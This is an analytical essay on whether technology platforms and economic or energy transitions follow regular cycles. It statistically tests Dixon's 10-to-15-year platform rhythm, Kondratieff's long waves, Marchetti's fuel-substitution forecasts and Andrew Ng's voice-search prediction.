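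On augmented reality, Evans wrote in 2020 that the optics were still a question for frontier science. Nobody knew whether ordinary-looking glasses could place a convincing object in the world in broad daylight. By early 2026 he had little to add. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026), he said of glasses and virtual reality that there was nothing to say that people had not said five years before. The Apple Watch has done much better, with a couple of hundred million in use by his estimate, but he calls it a smartphone accessory. The internet of things has spread too, and Evans's comment on it is that a street light that phones home when its bulb fails is not a new platform. (Virtual reality and voice, which Dixon expected to become the main way of controlling wearables, have long enough records to need their own sections.)

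The last row of the table matters most because people who now think Dixon's rhythm held point to ChatGPT as the event that arrived on time. Dixon listed chatbots among the many products that AI would improve, but a chatbot able to hold a general conversation was the one thing in the essay that he expected to take a while. Although he was right about AI itself, he expected the new era to come as a set of new devices, and ChatGPT was a website that ran on existing ones.

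The idea of a gestation phase also makes it hard to show that a candidate has failed. An awkward, expensive device in 2016 could have been an early form of the next major platform, as the Altair was for the PC, or a dud, and the two looked alike. Dixon compared his candidates to PCs in the 1970s and the internet in the 1980s. He set no limit on how long gestation can last, so someone who still believes drones will become a platform can say they are gestating today.

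### What two gaps can show

Dixon's three dates give two similar gaps, 12 years from the IBM PC to Mosaic and 14 years from Mosaic to the iPhone. One way to judge how much this similarity means is to calculate how often two gaps would be at least this close to equal if new eras began at random, at a constant average rate.

The three events span 26 years, with a midpoint in 1994. In a constant-rate process, if we know only when the first and last of three events happened, the middle one is equally likely to have happened at any time between them, whatever the average rate. The two gaps are at least as equal as 12 and 14 years if the middle event falls within a year of the midpoint, between 1993 and 1995. That window covers 2 of the 26 years, so the chance is 1 in 13.

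Counting in months makes the coincidence a little less striking. IBM announced its PC in August 1981, the first full version of Mosaic came out in April 1993, and Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007. The gaps are 140 and 170 months. If the middle date were placed at random between the other two, it would have to fall within a 30-month window out of 310 to make the gaps at least this even, a chance of about 1 in 10.

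So the regularity is mild evidence of a rhythm. It would be better evidence if somebody had proposed the rhythm before looking at the dates. Nobody did, and anyone who scans the history of an industry for patterns will come across plenty of one-in-ten coincidences. (People who see waves of about fifty years in economic history have the same trouble with few cases, and a longer list of wars and prices to choose from.)

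Suppose, though, that the rhythm is real. Platforms arrive at intervals that vary normally, in the bell-curve sense, around some typical length, and the only unknowns are the typical length and the amount of variation. The two gaps have an average of 13 years and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1.41. The range that should contain the next gap nine times out of ten is:

13 ± 6.31 × 1.41 × √(1 + 1/2) = 13 ± 10.9

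This gives a range of about 2 to 24 years after the iPhone, or 2009 to 2031. The multiplier of 6.31 comes from the t-distribution, which statisticians use when they have to estimate the spread from a small sample. It is so large because there are only two gaps, which can easily be close together by luck even if the true variation is large. If the true standard deviation were known to be 1.41, the multiplier would be 1.645 and the range would be about 10 to 16 years, close to the claimed 10 to 15. One gets a range like "every 10 to 15 years" by treating the spread of two observations as if it were a known fact about the industry.

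### Which events belong on the list

The analysis so far uses Dixon's three events. He dates each one from the product that set off rapid growth, which is reasonable, but other analysts would apply the same rule to more events.

IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, was the family of machines that made the mainframe a standard product. The minicomputer, a cheaper machine for a department or a small firm, took off with Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-8 in 1965. Amazon launched its cloud service, AWS, in 2006, and a large part of the software industry has since moved onto rented computers. Adding them one at a time gives:

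| Events counted | Gaps in years | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981, 1993, 2007 | 12, 14 | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| System/360 added | 17, 12, 14 | 14.3 | 2.5 |
| Minicomputer added | 1, 16, 12, 14 | 10.8 | 6.7 |
| Cloud added | 1, 16, 12, 13, 1 | 8.6 | 7.1 |

Adding only System/360 to the list puts one gap outside the 10 to 15 years but still supports a regular cycle. The gaps are then 17, 12 and 14 years, and if platforms arrived at random at a constant average rate, three gaps this equal would occur only about 1 time in 40. Adding the minicomputer and the cloud as well breaks the pattern. The standard deviation of the gaps between all six events is 82% of their average, which looks like chance, since samples of five gaps from the same random process typically give roughly 80 to 90%.

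Defenders can answer that the two additions, cloud computing and the minicomputer, are mistakes. There is a good case for counting cloud computing and the smartphone as one transition, because they arrived together and depended on each other. The minicomputer is harder to dismiss. Leaving it out as just a smaller and cheaper mainframe would mean leaving out the PC as just a smaller and cheaper minicomputer. Dixon also included it in the sequence he gave to show that computers keep shrinking, which runs from mainframes through minicomputers and PCs to smartphones and leaves out the internet. On the dates used here, the gaps in that sequence are 1, 16 and 26 years.

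Another way to restore the regular spacing while keeping the minicomputer is to date the mainframe from UNIVAC I (1951), the first computer sold commercially in the United States. The list is then 1951, 1965, 1981, 1993 and 2007, with gaps of 14, 16, 12 and 14 years. A process with a constant rate would produce gaps this regular less than once in 600 tries. But UNIVAC I's maker sold fewer than fifty of them, so by Dixon's rule the machine belongs to the mainframe's gestation phase, just as the Altair belongs to the personal computer's. The series therefore dates the mainframe from its gestation phase and every other platform from its growth phase.

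The same problem affects the dates for the three platforms that Dixon did use. The comparison of adoption speeds above gave three plausible start dates for each. They can be combined in 27 ways, and only two of those combinations put both gaps between successive platforms at 10 to 15 years. The earliest dates give gaps of 8 and 11 years, the middle dates give 16 and 9, and the latest give 14 and 12. So the 10-to-15-year rhythm appears in the dates when mass adoption took off, and any rhythm in the dates of inventions or first products is different.

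### ChatGPT, fifteen years after the iPhone

The best reply to these objections is that the forecast came true. In 2016 Dixon gave a range that ended in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year. Within two years, ChatGPT and its rivals had more American users than the internet had after five. A sceptic who objects that the sample is small has to explain why the next case fit the prediction.

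If ChatGPT began the next era, it only just fits Dixon's estimate of 10 to 15 years. It came out 15 years and 5 months after the iPhone, which is slightly outside the range, though counting by calendar year puts it at exactly 15. Dixon gave the figure as approximate, so the extra five months shouldn't count against it.

The prediction could have come true by chance even if platforms follow no regular cycle. Suppose that new platforms arrive at random, at a constant average rate of one every 13 years. The chance that a gap lasts more than 10 years is e^(−10/13), or 46%, and the chance that it lasts more than 15 is e^(−15/13), or 32%, so the chance of a gap between 10 and 15 years is about 15%. If any date from 2017 through 2022 counts as a correct prediction, the chance is 18%.

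If there is a rhythm, the bell-curve model based on two gaps, which gave the range of 2 to 24 years, puts the chance of a gap between 10 and 15 years at 61%. The chance without a rhythm is 15%, so the hit was about four times as likely with one. ChatGPT's timing should therefore multiply a person's odds that the rhythm is real by about four. Someone who had thought the probability was 10% should raise it to about 31%, and someone who had thought it was 50% should raise it to about 80%.

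Those figures overstate the evidence for the claim because they ignore the freedom to choose which event counts and when it began. For generative AI, the start could be 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. It could also be 2020, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers, or 2022, when it released ChatGPT. These dates fall 10, 13 and 15 years after the iPhone, so an analyst could call any of them on time. If ChatGPT had come out in 2026, a defender of the claim could still have dated the era from an earlier model. Being able to place the start anywhere in a five-year stretch effectively widens the window to 10 to 20 years. A new era would fall in that window 25% of the time under a constant-rate process and 76% of the time under the rhythm model. The ratio therefore drops from four to three, and the person who began at 10% ends up at 25%.

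Forecasters can also choose which technologies to count. The Dubberly chronology described earlier dates a wave of wearable computers from 2014, seven years after the iPhone. Anyone who accepted that date would have had to say that the next platform came early, and then treat generative AI as an additional one. Hardly anyone now counts wearables as an era, but that judgment relies on hindsight.

Only the 15-year gap from the iPhone to ChatGPT came after the forecast. People noticed the rhythm because of the earlier gaps of 12 and 14 years, so those two cannot count in full as a test of it. Taking all three together therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A constant-rate process would produce gaps this equal about 1 time in 100, or 1 in 64 if they are counted in months, which would be strong evidence if somebody had fixed the dates in advance.

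So ChatGPT's timing roughly triples the odds that there is some rhythm, but that does not make a rhythm likely unless one already thought it was. The timing is also not evidence for Dixon's six candidates, all of which were other technologies.

### Thompson's case that the series had ended

In January 2020, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in *The End of the Beginning* that there might be no major shift coming. Dixon had left that possibility open in his caveat.

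Thompson thought that the shifts in computing were steps along a single line. He was answering a familiar story that treats them as separate events, in which IBM dominated until the PC, Microsoft dominated until the web and mobile, and Google, Apple and Amazon will therefore lose their place when the next shift arrives. Mainframe users fed in punched cards and waited for the results, so they computed in batches and in one place. A PC let people compute whenever they liked, but they still had to go to a desk. The cloud then made programs and data available everywhere, and the phone made the screen available everywhere. Thompson treated cloud and mobile as one change that made computing continuous, and he called this the logical endpoint of the whole development. Treating them as one change is the best support for leaving AWS off Dixon's list.

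If past computing shifts were steps towards an endpoint, they would stop once it was reached, however regular they had been. This possibility undermines the claim that a new era comes every 10 to 15 years, which assumes that whatever spaced out past shifts is still at work.

Thompson drew a comparison with cars. After the first American car maker in 1895, founders started 34 more in the next five years, 233 in the first decade of the twentieth century and 168 in the 1910s. The number of new car makers then kept falling, reaching zero in the 1980s. Three companies ended up with most of the market. Yet cars had their greatest effect on society in the second half of the century, through suburbs and big out-of-town shops. Thompson suggested that Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Google might be the General Motors, Ford and Chrysler of this century, and that augmented reality, wearables and voice would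 be extensions of the phone and leave those companies dominant.

Dixon denied that the pattern of revolutions every 10 to 15 years was over, in a thread that a16z crypto, his firm's cryptocurrency arm, has published. He thought the car was a poor comparison because software can take far more forms than a machine can. He also thought Thompson had assumed that computers could improve only as they had before, by becoming faster, smaller and better supplied with data. Dixon argued that blockchains, the shared ledgers behind bitcoin and similar currencies, offered a different kind of improvement because they let computers make commitments that nobody can later break. He added that talented young people wanted a frontier of their own and were leaving large companies to find it.

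The last point shows that people want a new platform, not that they will get one. The point about kinds of improvement is right, and it identifies the main flaw in Thompson's essay. He measured progress by where and when a person can use a computer. That scale ends when people can use computers everywhere and at any time, but a technology can reach the end of one scale and still have plenty of room to improve on another. Dixon chose the wrong example, since investment went to AI, which changed what a computer can do without step-by-step instructions. Thompson's essay does not mention machine learning.

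Dixon's argument had also changed by then. In 2016 he had set bitcoin aside as a long-term project and named six kinds of device as candidates for the next era. In his reply to Thompson, he kept the same cycle but named blockchains instead.

Less than three years after Thompson's essay, OpenAI released ChatGPT. By August 2025 Thompson no longer saw cloud and phone as the endpoint. In Stratechery's *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner's Curse*, he dated the smartphone era from the iPhone in 2007 to ChatGPT in 2022 and wrote that a shift to AI was already under way. He redrew his 2020 diagram with a new stage after cloud and phone, consisting of AI agents that work without human involvement and devices that augment what people see. He made this stage conditional on the most optimistic AI scenarios.

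He also reversed his view of the large companies. In 2020 their advantages had seemed insurmountable to him. Now he thought the best way to forecast the smartphone market would have been to assume that earlier success was a handicap. Nokia and Microsoft lost because they trusted in strengths that no longer mattered. He noticed that Apple and Amazon had each adopted the view of AI that best suited its existing business. Apple treated it as a feature of the phone, and Amazon treated it as one more building block for its cloud customers. He did not predict that either company would fail, and he credited Google with adapting twice.

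Thompson's 2020 essay was right, and Dixon wrong, about how the next technology would reach people. Generative AI arrived through the phone and the cloud, as Thompson had expected of anything new, and no new device has replaced the phone. But Thompson wrongly concluded that there would be no more shifts, because each earlier one had changed where people used computers and that change had ended.

### What Evans takes from the list

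Evans has used the list of platforms for years and doubted it for almost as long. In December 2020 he wrote that the industry had had a new centre "roughly every fifteen years", and that smartphones were nearly fifteen years old. The obvious things had been built, Apple and Google had won, and people were asking what came next. A forecaster who trusted the pattern would have expected a new platform soon.

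Evans wrote instead that the sequence might be the wrong model, for two reasons. There were no more people to sell to, as he had pointed out in 2016, and a less visible sequence ran underneath the devices, from databases to client/server (software split between a central machine and the desktop), then open source, then cloud. He took machine learning to be next, with crypto as a possibility. He saw a clear reason why nothing might follow the smartphone for some time, but he doubted that anyone would say the same of machine learning, because innovation at this lower level never stops. Like Thompson, he also made a comparison with cars, suggesting that the smartphone was perhaps finished as an invention and that the new things would now happen around it.

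Evans's view was a better guide to the next two years than either Dixon's list or Thompson's endpoint. Evans expected no new device and put machine learning at the centre of the industry. However, he gave no dates and did not predict ChatGPT.

His current slides put generative AI fifth on the device list, after the smartphone, though in 2020 the same technology was on the other list. The move is defensible, since people use ChatGPT directly in a way they never used a database, and developers build on the models. But it changes what the interval between eras measures, because the first four items are machines or services that brought computing to a new group of people, while the fifth is a capability that runs on the others. If capabilities count, cloud (2006) should also be on the list, only one year before the smartphone (2007).

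In Farnam Street's *Benedict Evans*, a podcast transcript, Evans called himself a centrist who thinks AI is the biggest thing since the iPhone, but "only the biggest thing since the iPhone". He expects people to build everything new around AI for the next 10 or 15 years, and then around something else. He thinks its effects on jobs and productivity will resemble those of earlier platforms, and that in ten years people will think of it as software. Others compare AI to electricity or the industrial revolution.

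If AI belongs with the PC and the smartphone, we can reason about it from past platform transitions. If it is more like electricity, those transitions are the wrong reference class, however regular they were. Evans cannot use the list to settle this, because putting AI on it already assumes that AI belongs with the PC and the smartphone.

In November 2025 Evans conceded that large language models differ from earlier platforms in one respect. With PCs, the web and smartphones, people knew the physical limits of what could happen in the following year, but nobody knows how much better the models could get. He put a question mark on the list after generative AI. In his May 2026 slides he leaned the other way, reminding 25-year-olds that each earlier platform had also looked totally different from everything before it. This is a fair warning against treating excitement as evidence, but it is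 a weaker argument about how big the change will be, since people were also excited about electricity and were right to be.

In another interview, Lenny's Newsletter's *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, Evans compared AI's present stage to the internet in 1997. The timing fits well, since 1997 was four years after Mosaic and 2026 is four years after ChatGPT. But generative AI is more widely used than the internet was then. About a fifth of Americans were online in 1997, while about three fifths of working-age adults now use generative AI. Evans was mainly comparing what people could know at each stage. In 1997 the internet was clearly important, but nobody could have said which companies or uses would matter.

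Evans is much firmer about the phone. In the 2026 interview, Thompson asked whether the phone is already so portable that everything after it will be an accessory. People had once said that nothing would replace the PC either. Evans answered that the phone could do almost everything an ordinary consumer did on a PC, and was better in other ways. He said a device without a screen is worse than a phone, because people will still want to see the picture of a dog that a friend has sent, and will still need their apps. He allowed that this could change in some number of years. In his account, then, the current transition does not include a successor to the phone, and "the next platform" no longer means the next device that people carry.

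Evans mostly uses the sequence to work out what kinds of questions to ask, and his own advice is to "presume radical uncertainty". The podcast remark about 10 or 15 years goes further by implying a date. Counted from ChatGPT, it puts the next transition between 2032 and 2037. The gaps of 12, 14 and 15 years, treated as before, give a 90% range of about 8.5 to 19 years, or 2031 to 2041. This is much narrower than the 22-year range from two gaps, and would be a useful forecast if the rhythm were real. Without a rhythm, the chance that the next platform starts between 2032 and 2037 is again about 15%, so a correct prediction would be roughly as strong evidence for the rhythm as ChatGPT's arrival was. It would be stronger evidence if somebody wrote down beforehand what would count as a platform and which year would count as its start.

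## Long economic waves and energy substitution

Three gaps between platforms are too few to establish a rhythm, so a forecaster might look for patterns with a longer record. Since the 1920s, economists have reported waves of about fifty years in prices and output, using data that go back to the 1780s. In the 1970s, two researchers at an institute near Vienna fitted a formula to more than a century of energy statistics and used it to predict which fuels would replace others. Enough time has passed to check whether the waves recurred on schedule and whether the fuels replaced one another as predicted.

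### Kondratieff's 25 series

Nikolai Kondratieff headed the Conjuncture Institute, a Moscow centre that studied business conditions. In the mid-1920s he assembled 25 series of prices, wages, interest rates, trade and production, mostly from England, France and the United States. The longest ran from about 1780 to 1925. Hecht (2023), in *Are Long Waves 50 Years?*, reran his calculations and described his method.

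Kondratieff first fitted a trend to a series, either a straight line or a curve with one or two bends, and subtracted it. He then smoothed the deviations with a nine-year moving average. This flattened ordinary business cycles, which lasted seven to eleven years, so any remaining waves had to be longer. In English wholesale prices he put the low points at 1789, 1849 and 1896 and the high points at 1814, 1873 and 1920. The average wave was about 53 years long.

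He took those dates from the raw figures, although he thought the smoothed deviations were the better evidence. Hecht found that in the smoothed deviations, the first peak in English prices came in 1803, eleven years earlier than in the raw figures, and the next low came in 1830, nineteen years earlier. A rising or falling phase is supposed to last about 25 years, so the choice of method can move a turning point by most of a phase.

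According to Day's *The Theory of Long Waves*, Kondratieff thought a declining phase had begun in 1920 and forecast long depressions and brief recoveries. The slump of the 1930s made his forecast look prescient. He believed the waves came from the workings of capitalism itself. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, who took them up in the 1930s, traced them to clusters of major innovations.

### How random numbers make smooth waves

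Eugen Slutsky, a statistician at Kondratieff's institute, published the most famous objection in 1927. In the revised English version, *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (Slutsky, 1937), he asked whether chance alone could produce waves as regular as those in economic statistics.

A small example shows how it can. These are the first 25 digits in the RAND Corporation's book of random numbers:

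1 0 0 9 7 3 2 5 3 3 7 6 5 2 0 1 3 5 8 6 3 4 6 7 3

They jump about with no pattern. Now take the average of the first five digits, then of the second to the sixth, then of the third to the seventh, and so on:

3.4 3.8 4.2 5.2 4.0 3.2 4.0 4.8 4.8 4.6 4.0 2.8 2.2 2.2 3.4 4.6 5.0 5.2 5.4 5.2 4.6

The averages rise to 5.2, fall to 3.2, rise to 4.8, fall to 2.2 and rise again to 5.4. Someone who saw only the second row might well look for the cause of the slump in the middle.

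The waves appear because neighbouring averages share four of their five digits. Moving along one place drops one digit and adds another, so the average changes by only a fifth of the difference between them. A run of low digits, such as 2 0 1 3, lowers several averages in a row. The correlation between neighbouring averages is 4/5 for a five-item average and 9/10 for a ten-item one.

Slutsky summed the last digits of winning numbers in a government lottery, ten at a time. He plotted a stretch of the sums beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two curves were strikingly similar. He had chosen the stretch from a longer series, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. His other comparison is stronger. He summed the sums ten at a time and measured the lengths of 83 half-waves in the result. Their standard deviation was 48.6% of their average length, compared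 with 47.0% for 93 real business cycles in twelve countries.

His finding about short records matters most for forecasters. In one stretch of the artificial series, six successive waves had nearly equal lengths. He remarked that anyone with only a short series, like those in economic statistics, would be tempted to call the waves strictly periodic. In the longer series, the regularity broke down after a few waves and a different one replaced it.

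Mahon and Davies (2009) explain in *The Meaning of Slutsky* that economists have read this result in two ways. Some think the cycles are an illusion produced by the statistician's averaging. Others think the cycles are real, because random events such as harvests, wars and inventions each affect the economy for years, and their combined effects move in waves. Barnett (2006), in *Chancing an interpretation*, calls these the "statistical" and "real" interpretations. Slutsky did not deny that business cycles were roughly periodic.

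On either reading, the waves are of little use for forecasting. Each of Slutsky's sums adds ten consecutive random digits, so sums ten or more places apart are made from entirely separate draws. Today's sum therefore helps predict the next nine sums but not the tenth or any later one, however regular the past waves look.

### Whether the method produced the fifty years

Averaging can also favour waves of one particular length. The economist Simon Kuznets reported swings of about twenty years in economic growth, and in 1968 Philip Howrey showed that Kuznets's method might have produced them. As Pollock explains in *Cycles, Syllogisms and Semantics*, Kuznets took five-year averages and then subtracted from each the average ten years before it. A twenty-year cycle takes ten years to go from bottom to top, so the subtraction enlarges it. By Pollock's formula, the cycle comes out about 1.8 times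 as high, which more than triples its variance, while a ten-year cycle disappears. Data that fluctuate a little at every frequency would therefore appear to move mainly in twenty-year swings.

Kondratieff's nine-year average leaves a fifty-year wave at about 95% of its original height. If the yearly figures were independent random numbers, it would produce waves averaging about 13 years. Slutsky's demonstration therefore does not explain the fifty-year waves by itself.

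The trend that Kondratieff subtracted is a more likely source of his long waves. Pollock reports that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s removed trends from random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. This left large cycles whose length depended on the length of the sample. Prices behave somewhat like random walks.

Fitting a trend also guarantees a minimum number of waves around it. Any data must cross a straight line fitted by least squares, the usual method, at least twice. For a cubic, the curve with two bends that Kondratieff used for English prices, the minimum is four crossings. Four crossings divide the record into five stretches, alternately above and below the trend, or two and a half waves. His English price trend covered the 135 years from 1780 to 1914, so the cubic guaranteed waves averaging no more than 54 years, and he found 53.

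Curve fitting alone does not explain the waves in every series. Kondratieff fitted a straight line to the wages of English farm labourers from 1789 to 1913. Such a fit guarantees only that wages cross the line twice, which would make one and a half waves averaging 83 years, but Hecht repeated the fit and found waves of about 49 years.

A short record also can't establish much about a long cycle. Kang and Marmer (2022) found in *Modeling Long Cycles* that standard statistical inference becomes substantially distorted when a cycle is longer than 25% of the sample. A 50-year cycle is about 34% of Kondratieff's 145-year record.

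The size of the distortion depends on what the analyst removed from the data before testing. Kang and Marmer calculated how often a standard test designed to reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time would actually do so. For a cycle lasting 42% of the sample, the rate was about 6% if the analyst had subtracted only the average, 7 to 10% after removing a straight-line trend, and 10 to 19% after removing a slow swing as long as the sample itself. For a series like the farm wages, the usual margins of error would therefore be somewhat too narrow but still of some use. Kondratieff's more flexible trends probably increase the distortion, since removing more slow movement raised the error rate in every comparison at that cycle length.

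### The evidence for the waves

Hecht offers the most careful recent defence of long waves. His model estimates the trend and a short, a medium and a long cycle together, without a moving average. Across 16 of Kondratieff's series, the long cycle averaged 49.3 years and ranged from 39 to 61. The long cycles barely faded from one wave to the next, which Hecht takes as evidence that the economy generates them without outside shocks.

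This answers the objection about averaging but not the one about the trend, because his model for English prices still includes a cubic trend. Several of the records are also short. The French price series covers only 1858 to 1925, and the estimated cycle is about 61 years, roughly nine tenths of the record. For English coal production, the estimated cycle is 54 years in a 63-year record. Such records contain barely one wave, so the estimates cannot show that the wave repeats. The low rate of fading cannot show this either, because it describes a cycle that the analyst had already built into the model.

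Hecht also tested older data, the best way to add waves to the sample. English wholesale prices from 1661 to 1790 gave cycles of 49 to 58 years, depending on the method, but the record covered only about one and a half cycles. English wheat prices covered a longer period, from 1600 to 1790, and showed no fifty-year cycle; the three methods gave averages of 32 to 39 years. Hecht attributes this to the volatility of wheat prices. That may be right, but wheat was the only series that added more than 150 years of new data for testing the theory.

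In *A Hard-Science Approach to Kondratieff's Economic Cycle*, Modis (2024) looked for long waves in energy consumption rather than prices, which are distorted by inflation and speculation. He fitted a logistic curve to American energy consumption from 1850 to 2015 and found that actual consumption swung up to 20% above and below the curve in a wave of about 56 years. He also found waves of 54 or 56 years in bank failures, murders, deaths from cirrhosis, strong hurricanes and women's share of Nobel prizes.

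He concluded that the evidence was poor by scientific standards, though he found the graphs visually compelling. On average, a regular wave explained 33% of the variation in his graphs. When he compared 25,000 randomly generated series with the sunspot record, 2.5% had a correlation of at least 0.45, not far below his own average of 0.58. He added that chance matches would be even more likely for his murder and cirrhosis data, which contain only two or three waves.

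His treatment of sunspots and British prices also has the flaw that Howrey found in Kuznets's. He smoothed the sunspot numbers over 23 years and compared the result with a 54-year average. This method preserves swings of about 45 years most strongly and nearly erases short ones, so it would produce something like a Kondratieff wave from most series. For British prices he used 27 and 55 years, which favours swings of just under 50 years. Even then, a regular wave explained only 8.3% of the variation in prices.

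Modis also thinks the wave may be dying out. American energy use has departed from the pattern in timing and size since about 1990. He suggests that people may have changed their behaviour once they knew about the cycle. But the pattern fit two and a half waves and then faded, and Slutsky's random series produced patterns like that too.

### Whether innovations cluster

Long economic waves would be more useful for forecasting technology if Schumpeter was right that major innovations come in clusters. In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) tested this by combining earlier lists of basic innovations into one yearly count and comparing it with several precise definitions of clustering.

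The natural benchmark for clustering is a process in which innovations occur at random at a constant average rate. If that rate were one a year, about 37% of years would have no innovations and about 8% would have three or more. Silverberg and Verspagen found support only for their weakest definition of clustering, overdispersion, which means that the yearly counts varied more than such a process would produce, with more empty years and more crowded ones. This is some evidence against a constant rate, but it does not show that crowded years come at regular intervals, which a forecast of the next cluster would need.

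De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, fitted a model to yearly counts of basic innovations from 1764 to 1976 and found cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. However, five overlapping cycles can fit many different patterns, and none of the five is close to fifty years. The evidence on output is also unsettled. Diebolt (2014), in *Kuznets versus Kondratieff*, analysed long GDP series from several countries and found only a medium-length, Kuznets-type cycle, which contradicts Kondratieff's dates.

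### What Perez claims about timing

Technology investors today are more likely to cite the economist Carlota Perez than Kondratieff. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she dates the start of five technological revolutions from conspicuous events: Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, the *Rocket* steam locomotive in 1829, Carnegie's steelworks in 1875, Ford's Model T in 1908 and Intel's microprocessor in 1971.

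In Carlota Perez's account, each technological revolution spreads through the economy in a surge lasting roughly half a century. In the installation period, financiers pour money into the new technology and usually inflate a bubble. A crash follows, then a turning point in which governments and firms adapt. In the deployment period, the technology spreads widely and most of its benefits arrive.

Her claim is about the order of these phases. She does not say that prices or output rise and fall on a fifty-year schedule, so she prefers the term "great surges of development" to "long waves". She does not fix the length of the phases either, and the turning point in particular can last from months to many years. The gaps between her starting dates are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. Adding the shortest and longest gaps to 1971, her latest starting date, would put the start of the sixth revolution between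 2004 and 2034.

Even that range would not help date the arrival of AI, because the theory does not determine whether AI counts as a sixth revolution. Perez has argued that AI belongs to the information revolution that began in 1971. Her work therefore supports a warning about bubbles better than it supports a claim that a new platform is due.

### Substitution as a straight line

The fuel forecasts started with a formula for how one product replaces another. In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry, of the American company General Electric, published *A Simple Substitution Model of Technological Change*. They let f be the new product's share of the market, so that 1 − f is the old product's share, and proposed that

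ln(f / (1 − f)) = r(t − t0)

This is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, rewritten so that it plots as a straight line. The left-hand side is −2.2 at a share of 10%, zero at 50% and +2.2 at 90%. A forecaster can draw a line through two early shares and read off the date of any later share.

Suppose a new product had 5% of a market ten years ago and has 10% now. The line reaches 50% about 29 years from now. If the earlier share was really 6%, the line is flatter and reaches 50% about 40 years from now, so a one-point error in the earlier share shifts the forecast by about a decade.

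Fisher and Pry showed that their formula fitted seventeen substitutions, including synthetic fibres for natural ones and margarine for butter. They also assumed that a new product that had won a few per cent of the market would go on to take all of it. Their set of cases, like the list of past platforms, left out the failures, so it could not properly test that assumption.

Cesare Marchetti and Nebojsa Nakicenovic extended the formula to several competitors at once in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (1979). They worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna. In their version, each fuel passes through three phases:

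1. Its share grows along a straight line on the Fisher–Pry graph.
2. It saturates. Newer fuels keep growing along their own lines, and the oldest fuel still growing gets whatever they leave.
3. Its share declines along another straight line.

In Marchetti and Nakicenovic's substitution model, fuels lose market share in the order in which they entered the market: wood, then coal, then oil, then gas, with nuclear power to follow. World market shares followed the model closely from 1860 to the early 1970s, through two world wars and the Depression. Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that it was as though the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock".

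### Coal, gas and nuclear power fifty years on

Their lines showed coal falling to about a tenth of the world's energy around 2000 and gas supplying more than half in the early decades of this century. For a simple version of the forecast, the table draws a line through the rounded shares for 1950 and 1970 and extends it to 2024. The shares come from figures compiled by the website Our World in Data and include firewood and other traditional fuels.

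| Fuel | 1950 | 1970 | Line extended to 2024 | Actual share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 44% | 26% | 4% | about 25% |
| Gas | 7% | 15% | 64% | about 22% |
| Nuclear | none | under 1% | 9% | about 4% |

Nuclear power had no past trend to extend, so the table uses Marchetti's rule that a new fuel takes about a century to grow from 1% to 50% of the world market. Nuclear passed 1% around 1974.

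The forecast correctly predicted that gas would gain share and that oil, which was near its peak in the 1970s, would lose it. Oil has since fallen to about 30%. But coal has roughly six times its forecast share, gas has about a third of its forecast share, and nuclear power has less than half. Coal's share fell to about 22% around 2000, then rose again as China industrialised. Coal use grew even when its share did not, and the world burned more than two and a half times as much in 2024 as in 1970.

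The energy historian Vaclav Smil made this failure a central example in his case against long-range energy forecasting. In *Energy Transitions* (2010) and elsewhere, he argued that the system had no such clock. Fuels' market shares departed from the predicted lines soon after Marchetti and Nakicenovic published them, as oil prices jumped, governments intervened and nuclear construction stalled. Smil argued that transitions between fuels are slow and depend on prices, policy and the cost of replacing power stations and pipelines, all of which a curve fitted to past shares omits.

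Marchetti and Nakicenovic had already argued in 1979 that the energy system absorbs wars and slumps without changing course, since these had pushed fuels' market shares off the model's trend lines only temporarily. This was a reasonable inference from a century of data in which the shares had always returned. It also meant that a departure from the trend did not at first count against the model, which predicted a return. Arnulf Grübler, who worked on the same models at IIASA, later accepted that the transition between fuels had slowed markedly since the 1970s, and treated the slowdown as something to explain.

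The reply fails because it depends on a return that has not happened. In the simple version above, the line put gas at about 39% in 2000, when its actual share was about 20%. By 2024 the line had risen another 25 points, while the actual share had risen only two or three.

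## The forecast that voice would take over search

The forecast that people would speak half of all searches by 2020 came with no formula, so no one can rerun it to see where it went wrong, as anyone can with the energy forecast for which Marchetti and Nakicenovic published their formula. Most people who repeated the voice forecast did not know who had made it. It circulated mainly among marketers, who used it to persuade clients to prepare their websites for voice search.

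### From Baidu to comScore

The forecast began with Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who joined Baidu, China's largest search engine, as chief scientist in 2014. That September he told a meetup in San Francisco that in five years "50 percent of queries will be on speech or images", as VentureBeat (2014) reported. About one in ten Baidu queries already came by speech. He used "images" to mean searches such as pointing a phone at a handbag to find the model.

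The magazine *Fast Company* interviewed Ng the same month and reported that he expected speech and images to make up at least half of searches in five years if progress continued at its current rate. *No, 2020 will not be the year of voice search* (2019), an article from the Canadian marketing agency Adviso, quotes the passage. The condition comes from the journalist's paraphrase and is missing from the words VentureBeat quoted, so Ng may have been surer than the interview suggests.

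His reasons were largely about China. Of its 632 million internet users, 83% went online by phone, and many were new users who had never learned to search by typing. The search consultant Brodie Clark quotes a colleague who added that speaking is faster than entering Chinese characters on a phone. These reasons apply much less to Americans, who had been typing into search boxes since the 1990s.

Even for Baidu, 50% was a high estimate for growth at the "current rate". Speech had reached 10% of queries about two years after Baidu introduced it, an average of five percentage points a year, and another five years at that pace would have brought it to 35%. To reach 50% in that time, the share would have had to follow a logistic curve with a growth rate of about 0.44 a year, faster than the internet (0.36) or the smartphone (0.33) spread in the United States.

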